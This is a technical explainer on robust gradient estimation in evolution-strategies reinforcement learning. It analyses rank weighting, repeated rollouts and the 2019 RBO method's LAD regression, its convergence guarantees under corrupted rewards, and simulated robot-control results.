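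One false reward makes little difference. Whatever its size, it can change its own weight by at most 1 and each of the other weights by at most 1/k. In the example with 253 parameters and 100 perturbations, it shifts the weighted average of the perturbations by at most about 0.16. By comparison, if F is linear and all the rewards are true, that average has a component of about 0.28 along the gradient and a random error of about 0.46.

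Ranks have other advantages. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) points out that the update stays the same under any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order, so the scale of the rewards does not matter. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) notes that ordinary noise affects a rank-based method only when it is large enough to reverse the order of two candidates. Sorting also takes much less computation than solving a linear program, and it works even when there are fewer measurements than parameters, in which case the regression has no unique solution.

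If the false rewards are unrelated to the perturbations, their contributions point in random directions and tend to cancel. With a linear F, the expected rank-based update therefore points along the gradient at any corruption rate below one. The basic estimate also points along the gradient on average, but using ranks bounds the random error of each update.

Mania and colleagues object that using ranks changes the direction of the update and makes it hard to tell which objective the algorithm is maximising. With ranks, a policy that beats the next best by 1,000 points gets no more weight than one that beats it by a single point. This limits the effect of a false reward, but it also discards information when the 1,000-point margin is real.

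### How an adversary defeats rank weighting

Ranks limit the influence of each measurement, but an adaptive adversary can coordinate false values across many measurements. The following limit is derived here rather than taken from a published result. It assumes that F is linear and uses the simplest scheme related to rank weighting, which gives a measurement the weight +1 if it is above F(θ) and −1 if it is below.

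Let u_i be the component of g_i along the gradient. The correct weight is the sign of u_i, so each true measurement adds |u_i|/k to the component of the average along the gradient. As the number of measurements grows, the total approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80.

If the adversary reverses the sign of a measurement, it subtracts |u_i|/k instead. The most informative measurements are those with the largest |u_i|. They also have the largest true changes in reward, so an adversary who knows the true rewards can find them without knowing the gradient. Reversing all the measurements with |u_i| above a cutoff t leaves a component of

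√(2/π) (1 − 2e^{−t²/2}).

This is zero when e^{−t²/2} = 1/2, the same condition that determines ρ* for LAD. The adversary can cancel the component along the gradient by falsifying 23.9% of the measurements, and beyond that rate the expected update lowers the reward. Falsifying 10% leaves 48% of the component, and falsifying 20% leaves 12%. The weights j/k − 1/2 give extreme measurements more influence, and by the same calculation, reversing about 16.5% of the measurements is enough to cancel the component.

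LAD can recover the gradient exactly below ρ*, but sign weights cannot. An adversary who chooses which 10% of the measurements to falsify can add a component perpendicular to the gradient, turning the sign-weighted update by about 29 degrees, and taking more measurements does not reduce this angle.

### Averaging repeated rollouts

Another common remedy is to run each perturbed policy several times and average the rewards. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) describes this as a way to keep noise from putting candidates in the wrong order. Averaging r independent rollouts divides the standard deviation of the noise by √r, but each update requires r times as many rollouts.

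*Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (Wang and Lu, 2026) argues that a limited number of rollouts is better used for more updates than for more accurate rankings. The method replaces each rank weight with its expected value, given the uncertainty about the ranking. In tests that included policy search for reinforcement learning, it consistently improved results when the evaluation budget was small and noise often changed the ranking.

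Repeating a policy's rollouts does not remove an error that recurs in them. If a simulator bug rewards a certain movement, a policy that makes that movement will usually earn the false reward every time. A compromised worker can also falsify all the rollouts of the policies assigned to it.

Averaging repeated rollouts can make even independent glitches a bigger problem. One false reward that is off by δ shifts the average of r repeats by δ/r, and the chance that at least one reward is false grows with r. If each rollout has a 5% chance of returning a false reward, an average of ten includes at least one 40% of the time. Averaging before the regression therefore raises the corruption rate from 5% to 40%, above the 23.9% that LAD can withstand in the worst case. Taking the median of the repeats instead would remove most independent glitches, but not errors that recur in most of the repeats.

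## Estimating the policy gradient by robust regression, 2019

The remedies described so far change the rewards that enter the weighted average of ES but keep the average itself. Choromanski, Pacchiano and colleagues replaced the average with a regression in their method RBO, which they presented in *When random search is not enough*, posted in March 2019. In July they extended the method and retitled the paper *Provably Robust Blackbox Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, and it appeared under that title at that year's Conference on Robot Learning.

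### One update, step by step

In its simplest form, an RBO update has five steps:

1. Draw k perturbations z₁, …, z_k. Run each policy θ + z_i, and the unperturbed policy θ, to measure their total rewards.
2. Form the targets y_i = F(θ + z_i) − F(θ).
3. Find the vector v that minimises (1/2k)‖y − Zv‖_p^p + α‖v‖_q^q.
4. Take a step of size η along this estimate, to u = θ + ηv.
5. Replace u with the nearest point in the set Θ of allowed parameter vectors.

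In the third step, Z is the k × d matrix whose rows are the perturbations, and ‖x‖_p^p is the sum of |x_i|^p over the entries of x. The first term measures how badly v fits the k equations, and the second penalizes large entries of v, with weight α.

The last step matters only if the parameters have bounds. Choromanski and colleagues write it as maximising θ·u − ½‖θ‖² over Θ. This is the same as minimising ½‖θ − u‖², because the two expressions differ only in sign and by the constant ½‖u‖². They used a step size of η = 0.01 and a perturbation scale of σ = 0.1 in their experiments.

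As in basic ES, one false measurement of F(θ) corrupts all k targets. Mirrored pairs avoid this by using the target (F(θ + z_i) − F(θ − z_i))/2, which the March version also allows. But each equation then depends on two perturbed rollouts, and a false reward in either one corrupts it. An adversary who puts each false reward in a different pair can therefore reach the limit of 23.9% corrupted equations by falsifying about 12% of the rollouts.

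### The choice of error measure and penalty

Several standard regression methods are special cases of the formula in the third step:

| Setting | Method | Error measure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2, α = 0 | Least squares | Squared | None |
| p = 2, q = 2 | Ridge regression | Squared | Squared entries of v |
| p = 2, q = 1 | Lasso | Squared | Absolute entries of v |
| p = 1, q = 2 | Regularised LAD | Absolute | Squared entries of v |
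| p = 1, α = 0 | LP decoding | Absolute | None |

The penalty helps when there are too few measurements. If k is smaller than d, infinitely many vectors fit all the equations exactly, and the penalty selects among them. Ridge regression favours a short gradient, while the Lasso favours one with many zero entries, which is a good guess if only a few parameters affect the reward.

Resistance to outliers depends on p. For any p above 1, an equation's influence on the fit grows with its error r, in proportion to |r|^(p−1). RBO does not allow p below 1, so LAD (p = 1), with or without a penalty, is the only choice in this family that limits the influence of a false reward.

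The March version also mentions two robust losses outside the family. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so it too limits how much a large error can influence the fit. A least trimmed loss leaves the largest errors out of the sum.

The 23% guarantee applies only to LP decoding, and Kimiaei and Kungurtsev (2025), in *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers*, state that the figure depends on that variant's assumptions. Regression alone does not make an update robust. For example, Google's *es trainer lib* (2020), which trains policies for compiler optimisation, offers a regression-based gradient alongside basic ES, but this option defaults to ridge regression, whose estimate can also be ruined by one sufficiently false reward.

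### A worked example

Suppose a policy has two parameters and F is linear with gradient (2, −1). The learner tries five perturbations, and the fourth reported reward is 100 too low. The table gives the targets and the errors two candidate gradients make in predicting them.

| Perturbation | True target | Reported target | Error at (2, −1) | Error at (−18, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
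| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −20 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | −97 | −100 | −60 |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | −3 | 0 | −40 |

The plain average multiplies each perturbation by its reported target:

(1/5) [2(1, 0) − 1(0, 1) + 1(1, 1) − 97(1, −1) − 3(−1, 1)] = (1/5)(−91, 94) = (−18.2, 18.8).

With the true fourth target it would have been (1.8, −1.2), close to the gradient.

Least squares solves the equations ZᵀZv = Zᵀy, which here are

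4v₁ − v₂ = −91

−v₁ + 4v₂ = 94.

The least-squares solution is (−18, 19). Its dot product with the true gradient is −55, so a small step along it lowers the reward. Least squares gives this vector because its squared errors add up to 6,000, compared with 10,000 for the true gradient.

A ridge penalty does not help, because the estimate still points the wrong way for every α. With α = 1, for example, the penalty shortens it to about (−6.1, 6.3).

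The absolute errors add up to 140 at (−18, 19) but only 100 at (2, −1). LAD returns (2, −1) exactly, and so does regularised LAD with q = 2 if α is at most 1/30. Above that value, the penalty moves the estimate away from the true gradient.

### Checking the recovery condition

The recovery condition from error correction theory proves that (2, −1) is the best of all vectors, not only the better of the two compared. The condition requires the clean entries of Zw to outweigh the false ones for every nonzero direction w.

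For w = (a, b), the absolute entries of Zw are |a|, |b|, |a + b|, |a − b| and |a − b|. The fourth measurement is the false one. Subtracting its entry from the sum of the other four leaves

|a| + |b| + |a + b|,

which is positive unless a and b are both zero. The condition holds, and LAD would return (2, −1) whatever the fourth report was.

The result depends on which measurement is false. Suppose the third target is reported as 101 instead of 1, and the others are correct. In the direction (1, 1), the false entry has size 2, which equals the total size of the clean entries. Every vector on the line segment from (2, −1) to (52, 49) has a total absolute error of 100, so LAD does not single out the correct one.

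Two false measurements can do more harm. If the fourth and fifth targets are reported as −97 and 97, LAD returns (−48, 49) because the total error there is 100, compared with 200 at the true gradient.

In this example, 20% of the measurements are false, which is less than ρ*. But ρ* applies to Gaussian perturbations with very many measurements per parameter, and here there are only 2.5.

### Orthogonal perturbations as ridge regression

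Regression also explains an earlier improvement to ES. In *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018), Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues made the perturbations exactly perpendicular to one another while keeping the distribution of each one Gaussian. At most d vectors can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so when k is larger than d, they draw the perturbations in separate blocks of d.

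They prove that, for k mirrored pairs with k ≤ d, this lowers the mean squared error of the gradient estimate by

((k − 1)/k) ‖∇F_σ(θ)‖².

The result still holds if each reward contains independent noise that averages to zero. For a linear F, independent perturbations give a mean squared error of (d + 1)/k times the gradient's squared length. With 253 parameters and 253 pairs, making the perturbations perpendicular reduces the error from just over 1 to about 0.008 times the gradient's squared length. The remaining error comes from the random lengths of the perturbations and disappears if they all have length σ√d.

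The July version of RBO shows that, with k = d perpendicular perturbations of that length, orthogonal ES is a case of ridge regression. The ridge estimate is

v = (ZᵀZ + 2kαI)⁻¹ Zᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The rows of Z are perpendicular and have squared length σ²d, so ZZᵀ = σ²dI. Since Z is square, ZᵀZ is the same matrix, and the inverse becomes division by a number. Writing z_i = σg_i gives

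v = [σ²/(σ² + 2α)] · (1/dσ) Σ y_i g_i.

The part after the brackets is the ES estimate. The factor in brackets only shortens it, and a larger step size makes up for that. For example, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the factor is one third, so the step size has to be three times as large. With α = 0, the two estimates are identical.

Orthogonal perturbations remove the distortion that occurs in ES with a moderate number of independent perturbations, but they do not protect against false rewards. With k = d, some vector fits all the equations exactly, including those with false rewards, and LAD would return that vector.

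### Reusing old measurements

ES discards its measurements after each update because the formula for ∇F_σ requires fresh perturbations drawn around the current θ, and the old ones are centred on the previous θ. Regression can reuse old measurements as long as the point where each was taken is known, and the perturbations need not be Gaussian or independent.

Suppose an earlier rollout at the parameter vector p earned the reward r. Relative to the new θ, the perturbation is p − θ and the target is r − F(θ). The learner adds this equation to the new ones, which saves a rollout. The approximation is good only if p is near θ, so RBO reuses only nearby measurements.

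The March version gives two rules for choosing which old measurements to reuse. The "static trust region" keeps every old measurement within a fixed radius R of the new parameters. The "dynamic trust region" keeps the nearest measurements, up to a fixed fraction τ. Choromanski and colleagues used the dynamic rule with τ = 5% in their March experiments. With 100 measurements per update, that replaces about five rollouts.

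The algorithm stores the reused measurements along with the new ones, so a measurement, including one with a false reward, can be used in several updates while it remains close enough. The convergence theorems for RBO avoid this complication by setting τ to zero.

### Following a gradient field

The July version reuses each measurement within the same update. It estimates the gradient at θ and at all the perturbed points, then interpolates between these estimates to get a gradient at every nearby point. The update follows the resulting gradient field instead of taking one straight step.

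The first stage needs no new rollouts because the learner already has rewards at k + 1 points, namely θ and the k perturbed policies. It takes each point in turn as the base, treats the other k as perturbations of it, and solves the same regression, which gives k + 1 gradient estimates.

These estimates are somewhat less accurate away from θ. Two points obtained by independent Gaussian perturbations of θ are typically about √2 times as far from each other as from θ. The bound on the Taylor remainder grows with the square of the distance, so the bound doubles.

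The second stage interpolates with a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that determines how much a value at one point influences the estimate at another. An ordinary kernel returns a single number. Gradients are vectors, so RBO uses a matrix-valued kernel, which returns a d × d matrix and can let one entry of a gradient influence another. The interpolated gradient at x is

G(x) = Σ K(x_i, x) c_i,

where the sum runs over the k + 1 points. The vectors c_i come from a least-squares fit to the k + 1 estimated gradients, with a penalty that keeps G smooth. Choromanski and colleagues built their kernels from radial basis functions, whose value depends only on the distance between two points.

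The third stage solves the differential equation

dθ/dt = G(θ).

Euler's method, for example, takes many short steps and re-evaluates G after each one, so its path can bend as the slope changes. An ordinary update keeps to the direction estimated at its starting point.

A false reward does more harm in this version. LAD can discount it when it is one of the k perturbed rewards in a regression, but when it belongs to the base point, it shifts all k targets. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all the other points lie on the same side of a perturbed point, so a steep false slope can fit most of the shift. With many perturbations, an error of δ changes the gradient estimated at that point by a vector of length about |δ|/(σ√d). For 253 parameters, σ = 0.1 and an error of 1,000, that length is about 630.

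Choromanski and colleagues state that LP decoding yields accurate gradients throughout the neighbourhood with up to 23.9% of the measurements corrupted. This can hold only at base points whose own rewards are correct. The interpolation minimises squared errors, so it cannot be relied on to reject gradients from base points with corrupted rewards.

### The cost of the regression

LP decoding solves a linear program with k + d unknowns and 2k inequalities. With 253 parameters and 1,000 perturbations, the program has 1,253 unknowns and 2,000 inequalities, and standard software can solve it quickly. The rollouts take much longer. If each has 1,000 time steps, the update needs a million steps of simulation. On a physical robot, 1,000 rollouts of 20 seconds would take more than five and a half hours. Choromanski and colleagues describe the computation needed to estimate the gradients as negligible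 compared with the rollouts.

The gradient-flow version solves k + 1 regressions per update instead of one, but they are independent and can run on different machines. Interpolating directly with 1,001 points and 253 parameters would mean solving 253,253 equations together, one for each entry of the vectors c_i. RBO avoids this with separable kernels, which multiply an ordinary kernel by a fixed matrix. If that matrix is the identity, the problem reduces to one system of 1,001 equations, solved for 253 right-hand sides. Random feature maps, which approximate a kernel with a limited number of random functions, reduce the computation further. Choromanski and colleagues found that the gradient-flow version needed many fewer perturbations per update than basic ES.

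For large policies, the main limitation is the number of rollouts. Error correction requires more measurements than parameters, so a network with a million weights would need over a million rollouts for each update. RBO therefore relies on the compact policies of the 2018 paper on orthogonal ES. These use Toeplitz matrices, whose entries are equal along each diagonal, so a 41 × 41 matrix has 81 free entries instead of 1,681. In that paper, Choromanski and colleagues solved most of the robot tasks in OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems, with fewer than 300 parameters. Their networks had up to 13 times fewer parameters than those of Salimans and colleagues.

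The small size also limits the computation needed to make the perturbations orthogonal. The usual method, the Gram–Schmidt procedure, subtracts from each random vector its components along the earlier ones, and the learner has to repeat it at every update. For larger policies, the 2018 paper builds the perturbations from Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are already orthogonal.

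### What changed between March and July 2019

The March version contained the regression objective, LP decoding and the reuse of old measurements. The July version added gradient flows and the proof that orthogonal ES is a special case. It also listed regularised LAD among the settings and kept only the dynamic rule for reusing measurements.

The main claim about corruption also changed. The March abstract reports that training succeeded in experiments with up to 25% of the measurements arbitrarily corrupted. The July abstract instead gives the theoretical guarantee of up to 23%, which was already in the March version. The two figures do not conflict, even though 25% is above ρ*, because ρ* is a limit only for an adaptive adversary.

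## What the 2019 guarantee says and assumes

The theory behind RBO consists of a lemma that bounds the error of a single gradient estimate and two theorems that cover the effect of that error over a whole training run. All three apply only to LP decoding, the variant of RBO that uses LAD without a penalty.

### The error of one gradient estimate

The lemma assumes that the gradient of F changes by at most λ times the distance moved. It also assumes that at most a share ρ* of the measurements take arbitrary values and that each of the others lies within ε of the truth. Choromanski and colleagues conclude that LP decoding with σ = √(ε/(dλ)) estimates the gradient with an error of order √(εdλ) if k is at least a certain multiple of d. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as d grows.

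The derivation starts from a single clean target. With the perturbation written as σg_i, where g_i is standard Gaussian,

y_i = σ g_i·∇F(θ) + Taylor remainder + measurement error.

The remainder is at most λσ²‖g_i‖²/2. The squared length of g_i is close to d and hardly ever exceeds 2d (for 253 parameters, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁶), so the remainder is at most σ²dλ. Dividing the equation by σ gives the decoding problem of 2007, with standard Gaussian rows and a small error in each clean equation of at most

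σdλ + ε/σ.

The theorem of Dwork and colleagues implies that the error of the LAD estimate is at most a constant c₃ times this sum. The sum has its minimum value, 2√(εdλ), at σ = √(ε/(dλ)), where its two terms are equal.

For a policy with d = 250, λ = 10 and ε = 1, the sum is smallest at σ = 0.02, where each term is 50 and the sum is 100. At σ = 0.1 the sum is 260, of which 250 comes from curvature. At σ = 0.004 it is again 260, but 250 comes from measurement error. Making the rewards four times as accurate only halves the minimum sum.

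Ordinary finite differences have an error bound of the same order even without false rewards, so robustness is not the cause of the floor. Their best perturbations also have a similar length, since σ√d = √(ε/λ) does not depend on d. Berahas and colleagues note that once the true gradient is shorter than a multiple of √(εdλ), the estimate may no longer point uphill, and training can stall. Overestimating ε or λ when setting σ makes this happen earlier. The same balance appears in *Wall-Clock Complexity for Zeroth-Order Optimization with Tunable Oracle Fidelity* (2026), where an adversary may shift every measurement by up to a fixed bound. For functions as smooth as F, the best perturbation scale is again proportional to the square root of that bound.

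LP decoding adds tolerance of errors of any size in some of the measurements. More recent theory does not always cover such errors. For example, the corruption model in *Stochastic Adaptive Optimization with Unreliable Inputs* (2025) allows occasional large errors but limits their size.

### From one estimate to a trained policy

The first convergence theorem needs several more assumptions:

- F is concave, and its slope never exceeds L.
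- The set Θ of allowed parameters is convex, and no two of its points are more than B apart.
- In every update, at most a share ρ* of the perturbed measurements are false.
- The learner reuses no old measurements.
- The step size at update t is η_t = B/(L√(t+1)), and the perturbation scale σ_t is at most L/(dλ√(t+1)).

If θ* is the best policy in Θ, then after T updates, with probability at least 1 − γ,

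F(θ*) − (1/T) Σ F(θ_t) ≤ (13/2) BL/√T.

This holds for any T up to γ exp(c₁d), for some constant c₁. T is limited because each update has a small chance of a bad draw of perturbations, and these chances add up.

The factor 13/2 comes from following the distance D_t between θ_t and θ*. Since F is concave, the gap F(θ*) − F(θ_t) is at most ∇F(θ_t)·(θ* − θ_t). Replacing the true gradient by an estimate that is off by Δ_t changes this product by at most BΔ_t. Moving to the nearest point of Θ after a step never increases the distance to θ*. Together these facts give

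2(F(θ*) − F(θ_t)) ≤ (D_t² − D_{t+1}²)/η_t + η_t(L + Δ_t)² + 2BΔ_t.

Choromanski and colleagues take Δ_t = σ_t dλ. The limit on σ_t keeps this below L/√(t+1). Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T, summing over all T updates gives the following bounds on the three terms.

| Term | Reason | Sum over T updates |
|---|---|---|
| (D_t² − D_{t+1}²)/η_t | Nearly everything cancels, leaving at most B²/η_{T−1} | BL√T |
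| η_t(L + Δ_t)² | Each is at most 4L²η_t | 8BL√T |
| 2BΔ_t | Each is at most 2BL/√(t+1) | 4BL√T |

The total is 13BL√T. Dividing by 2T gives the bound.

The bound is weak in absolute terms. No two allowed policies are more than B apart and the slope is at most L, so the gap can never exceed BL, and the theorem's bound is no tighter than this for the first 42 updates. Guaranteeing an average gap of 1% of BL takes 422,500 updates. The bound applies to the average reward of all the policies visited, but since F is concave, the policy with the averaged parameters does at least as well as that average.

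### The faster rate

The second theorem adds the assumption that F is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature μ. With η_t = 1/(μ(t+1)) and σ_t ≤ L²/(dBμλ(t+1)), the bound improves to

(6L²/μ) (1 + log T)/T.

Strong concavity cancels the first term of the sum, because 1/η_t grows by exactly μ per update. The other two terms contribute 4 and 2, for a total of 6, provided that σ_t dλ stays below L. Halving this total, as in the first theorem, would give 3.

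Choromanski and colleagues call this a linear convergence rate, which in optimisation usually means geometric convergence, where every update reduces the error by a constant factor. The rate here is much slower, since (1 + log T)/T falls by a factor of about 7 between 100 and 1,000 updates and about 8 between 1,000 and 10,000. A geometric method that matched the first reduction would reduce the error by a factor of more than 300 million over the next 9,000 updates.

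### Corruption close to the limit

Both theorems and the lemma allow "at most" ρ* of the measurements to be false and treat the constants as universal. But they rely on a theorem by Dwork and colleagues that guarantees recovery only for ρ strictly below ρ*, with constants that depend on ρ, because the margin in the proof vanishes at ρ*.

The claim in the conference version's abstract still holds after this correction, since 23% is below 23.9%. For any fixed rate below ρ*, the constants are finite but can be very large. The next table applies the growth rate from the 2007 proof, 2π/(ρ* − ρ)³ measurements per parameter, to a policy with 253 parameters. The last column gives c₃, the factor by which LAD can amplify small errors when the number of measurements is very large.

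| Corruption rate | Measurements per parameter | Rollouts per update | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,300 | 590,000 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 106,000 | 27 million | 17 |
| 23% | 8.5 million | 2.2 billion | 72 |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The 2007 proof does not cover the March robot tests, even at 10% corruption, because they used at most about 48 measurements per parameter.

The constant c₃ can also make the guarantee weaker than the abstract's phrase "to high accuracy" suggests. In the example with 250 parameters, the small errors add up to at least 100. Multiplying that minimum by c₃ gives an error bound of 470 at 10% corruption and 7,200 at 23%. If the true gradient has length 1,000, the second bound does not guarantee the right sign.

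The limit is higher than 23.9% in some of the situations that motivated RBO. For example, Choromanski and colleagues mention training with some rollouts from an inaccurate simulator and the rest from the real system. If the learner assigns perturbations to the two at random, the locations of the errors do not depend on the perturbations. LAD can withstand any rate of this fixed-support corruption below one half.

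### Exact rewards and shrinking perturbations

The convergence theorems use a simpler version of the lemma, with Δ_t = σ_t dλ, which omits c₃ and the measurement error ε. Omitting c₃ is harmless if the clean rewards are exact, because the learner can divide σ_t by c₃ and get the same bound.

Omitting ε matters more because the theorems require σ_t to shrink towards zero, which makes ε/σ_t grow without limit. Suppose L = 1,000 in the example with 250 parameters. The largest allowed σ_t is then 0.4 at the first update, 0.02 at the 400th and 0.004 at the 10,000th. The sum of the two errors falls to its minimum of 100 at the 400th update, then rises to 260 by the 10,000th.

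The obvious remedy is to stop shrinking σ at √(ε/(dλ)). The gradient error then levels off at Δ, and the same proof gives an average gap that approaches BΔ instead of zero. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) contains a comparable result for training on several machines, some of which send false data. When the loss is convex, the final loss exceeds the minimum by at most about 16Δ times the initial distance from the optimum.

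Choromanski and colleagues kept σ and η fixed in their experiments and reused old measurements, so the theorems do not directly apply to those runs. An old perturbation, measured from the new θ, includes the step taken since then, so the rows of the regression are no longer the independent Gaussian vectors that the 2007 theorem requires.

### A false baseline

The theorems allow false rewards only for the perturbed policies. The baseline F(θ), which enters all k targets, has to be correct.

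In the one-parameter example, the perturbations are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the true gradient is 2. If the reported F(θ) is 1 too high, the targets become −1.4, −1.2, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. Dividing each target by its perturbation gives slopes of 7, 12, −8, −3 and −1.33, and their weighted median is −1.33. LAD therefore returns a gradient with the wrong sign, even though all five perturbed rewards are correct.

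More measurements help surprisingly little, as a rough calculation that is not in the 2019 paper shows. Reversing the signs of both a Gaussian perturbation and its target leaves the regression problem unchanged. A shift of δ in every target is therefore equivalent to an error of +δ or −δ, chosen at random, in every target, and no clean targets remain for LAD to fit. Suppose the estimate lies at a distance r/σ from the true gradient. As r increases, the average absolute error rises at the rate 2φ(|δ|/r), where φ is the standard normal density, which is almost zero for small r. Chance patterns in the perturbations lower it at a rate of about √(d/k). The two rates are equal at

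r = |δ|/√(ln(2k/(πd))).

Because the logarithm grows slowly, LAD's gradient error falls only from about 0.7|δ|/σ with ten measurements per parameter to 0.5|δ|/σ with 100 and 0.4|δ|/σ with 1,000. For least squares, the corresponding factors are about 0.33, 0.10 and 0.03. LAD is therefore less accurate than least squares when the baseline is wrong.

### Fitting an intercept

One repair is to treat the baseline as an unknown. The learner minimises

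Σ |F(θ + z_i) − b − z_i·v|

over both v and a number b, the intercept, which takes the place of F(θ). This adds one unknown to the linear program and saves a rollout. In the one-parameter example, adding an intercept to the shifted targets gives b = −1 and v = 2, which fits all five exactly.

Adding an intercept does not lower the limit on corruption when there are many measurements per parameter. With the intercept, the entries whose weights matter in the recovery condition are normally distributed with a mean that need not be zero. The share of entries, taken from the largest down, that carries half the weight is 23.9% if the mean is zero, 24.1% if it is half a standard deviation, and 25.9% if it is a full standard deviation. As the mean grows further, the entries become more equal and the share approaches one half. The adversary's best choice is therefore a mean of zero, which gives the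 same limit as without the intercept.

An intercept can also remove much of the curvature error. If F curves equally in all directions, the Taylor remainder is proportional to the squared length of the perturbation, which varies little in high dimensions. With 250 parameters, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 9% of its mean, and the intercept b absorbs the mean's contribution. The benefit is smaller if F curves sharply in only a few directions.

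### Pairing the perturbations

Mirrored pairs also remove the need for a baseline, but one false reward spoils the equation for its whole pair, so the worst-case limit drops to about 12% of the rollouts. If rollouts fail independently of each other and of the perturbations, the limit of one half on false equations corresponds to about 29% of the rollouts. Under the same assumption, the limit would be almost 50% of the rollouts if the regression fitted an intercept instead of using pairs.

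In return, pairing cancels the second-order part of the Taylor remainder. If the second derivatives of F change by at most M times the distance moved, the best achievable error is of order √d (Mε²)^{1/3}, the same order that Berahas and colleagues find for finite differences with mirrored pairs. Dividing ε by 8 then divides this error by 4, compared with about 2.8 under the original lemma.

The learner can also run mirrored pairs but give each reward its own equation, with one intercept shared by all the equations. The two members of a pair have the same second-order error and opposite perturbations, so if all rewards are clean, these errors cancel in LAD as well. A false reward corrupts only its own equation, and the worst-case limit is again 23.9% of the rollouts.

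### When the reward is not concave

The expected reward of a neural-network policy is rarely a concave function of its weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weight vector but not the policy's behaviour. If F were concave, the average of the original and swapped vectors would give a policy at least as good, but averaging makes the two units identical, which usually makes the network worse. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems need structural assumptions and report that training succeeded without them.

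The lemma on single gradient estimates does not need concavity, only smoothness near θ. A useful, if weaker, result about training follows from it. Suppose Θ has no boundary and the learner takes steps of size 1/λ along an estimate v. Smoothness then implies

F(θ + v/λ) ≥ F(θ) + (1/2λ)(‖∇F(θ)‖² − ‖v − ∇F(θ)‖²).

The reward rises whenever the error of the estimate is smaller than the gradient. If the error never exceeds Δ, adding up T such steps shows that the smallest squared gradient length along the way is at most

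2λ(F(θ*) − F(θ₀))/T + Δ².

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, give a bound of this form for training when some of the machines are dishonest. Under such a bound, the learner reaches a region where the slope is at most about Δ. That region may surround the best policy, a mediocre local maximum or a saddle point.

Even the smoothness assumption can fail. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies tasks of unlimited length, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If small differences between trajectories grow exponentially at a rate above −log γ, the total reward can be a fractal function of the parameters, with no gradient to estimate. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a growth rate of 0.02 per step, the total reward can change in proportion to the square root of the change in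 the parameters. Reducing σ to a quarter would then double the apparent slope. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the double pendulum as an example of a system with a fractal reward, whereas a single pendulum's reward is smooth.

Robot rollouts have a fixed length, and in that case, according to the 2023 paper, F is smooth as long as the dynamics are differentiable. But λ can still be very large if small differences grow quickly during a rollout, and √(εdλ) grows with it. Berahas and colleagues instead suggest treating a rough function as a smooth one plus a bounded error. If F stays within ε of some smooth function near θ, the lemma applies to the gradient of that function, with the roughness of F counted as measurement error.

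## The robot-control tests of 2019

Choromanski and colleagues tested RBO on simulated robots with some of the rewards corrupted, and compared it with ARS, TRPO and PPO. RBO did best in most of these tests, sometimes by a wide margin, but error correction can explain only part of its success.

### Robots and policies

Most of the tests use OpenAI Gym robots simulated in MuJoCo. Besides Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, these include HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions, and Pusher, an arm that has to push an object to a target. The policies are either linear or neural networks with two hidden layers of 41 units each and Toeplitz weight matrices. The Toeplitz structure reduces the Swimmer network from 2,173 parameters to 253, made up of 171 connection weights and 82 biases.

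The Minitaur is a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics, with two motors for each leg. Choromanski and colleagues trained its policies in a second physics simulator, PyBullet. A trajectory generator moves the legs in a regular cycle and the policy only adjusts that motion, so it does not have to learn to walk from scratch. In the first task, the robot walks straight at a target speed that changes during the rollout, and RBO trains a policy with 84 parameters. In the second, the robot follows a curved path, which is harder because the legs cannot step sideways. This policy has 340 parameters. It learned to steer well in both of two training runs, each with 1,500 updates and 170 perturbations per update.

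### Rewards with a fifth of the measurements false

The July version reports median rewards from training with 20% of the measurements corrupted. Three of the robots show how much the gap between the methods varies:

| Robot | RBO | ARS | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,230 | 172 | 996 | 312 |
| Humanoid | 4,865 | 2,355 | 2,028 | 2,129 |
| Hopper | 1,503 | 1,408 | 427 | 256 |

Choromanski and colleagues wrote in their July abstract that RBO trains policies effectively on several tasks where "all other RL approaches collapse". This fairly describes the results on Walker2d, and on Swimmer, which ARS failed to learn. It does not fit Hopper, where ARS came within about 6% of RBO, or HalfCheetah with a linear policy, where RBO reached 4,220 and ARS 4,205. Kimiaei and Kungurtsev nevertheless cite the 2019 experiments as confirmation that RBO keeps working under heavy noise where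 other blackbox methods fail.

Some of the scores are also less impressive than they look, because the robots earn points just for staying upright. Hopper earns one point per time step this way, and a rollout lasts at most 1,000 steps, so standing still for a whole rollout would earn it about 1,000 points. Humanoid earns five points per step, so standing still would earn it about 5,000, slightly more than RBO's median. It is therefore unclear from the median alone whether RBO's Humanoid walked.

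### The March results

The March version contains five tests with corrupted rewards.

| Robot | Policy | Corrupted measurements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Linear | 100 of 500 | RBO exceeded 1,200; ARS, TRPO and PPO did not learn |
| HalfCheetah | Network | 15% | RBO outperformed ARS |
| Walker2d | Network | 15% | RBO and ARS learned about equally well |
| Minitaur | Linear part, 84 parameters | 400 of 4,000 | RBO learned to walk stably |
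| Minitaur | Linear part, 84 parameters | 8 of 32 | RBO learned much faster than ARS |

The run with 4,000 perturbations occupied a cluster of 4,000 machines, one for each perturbation.

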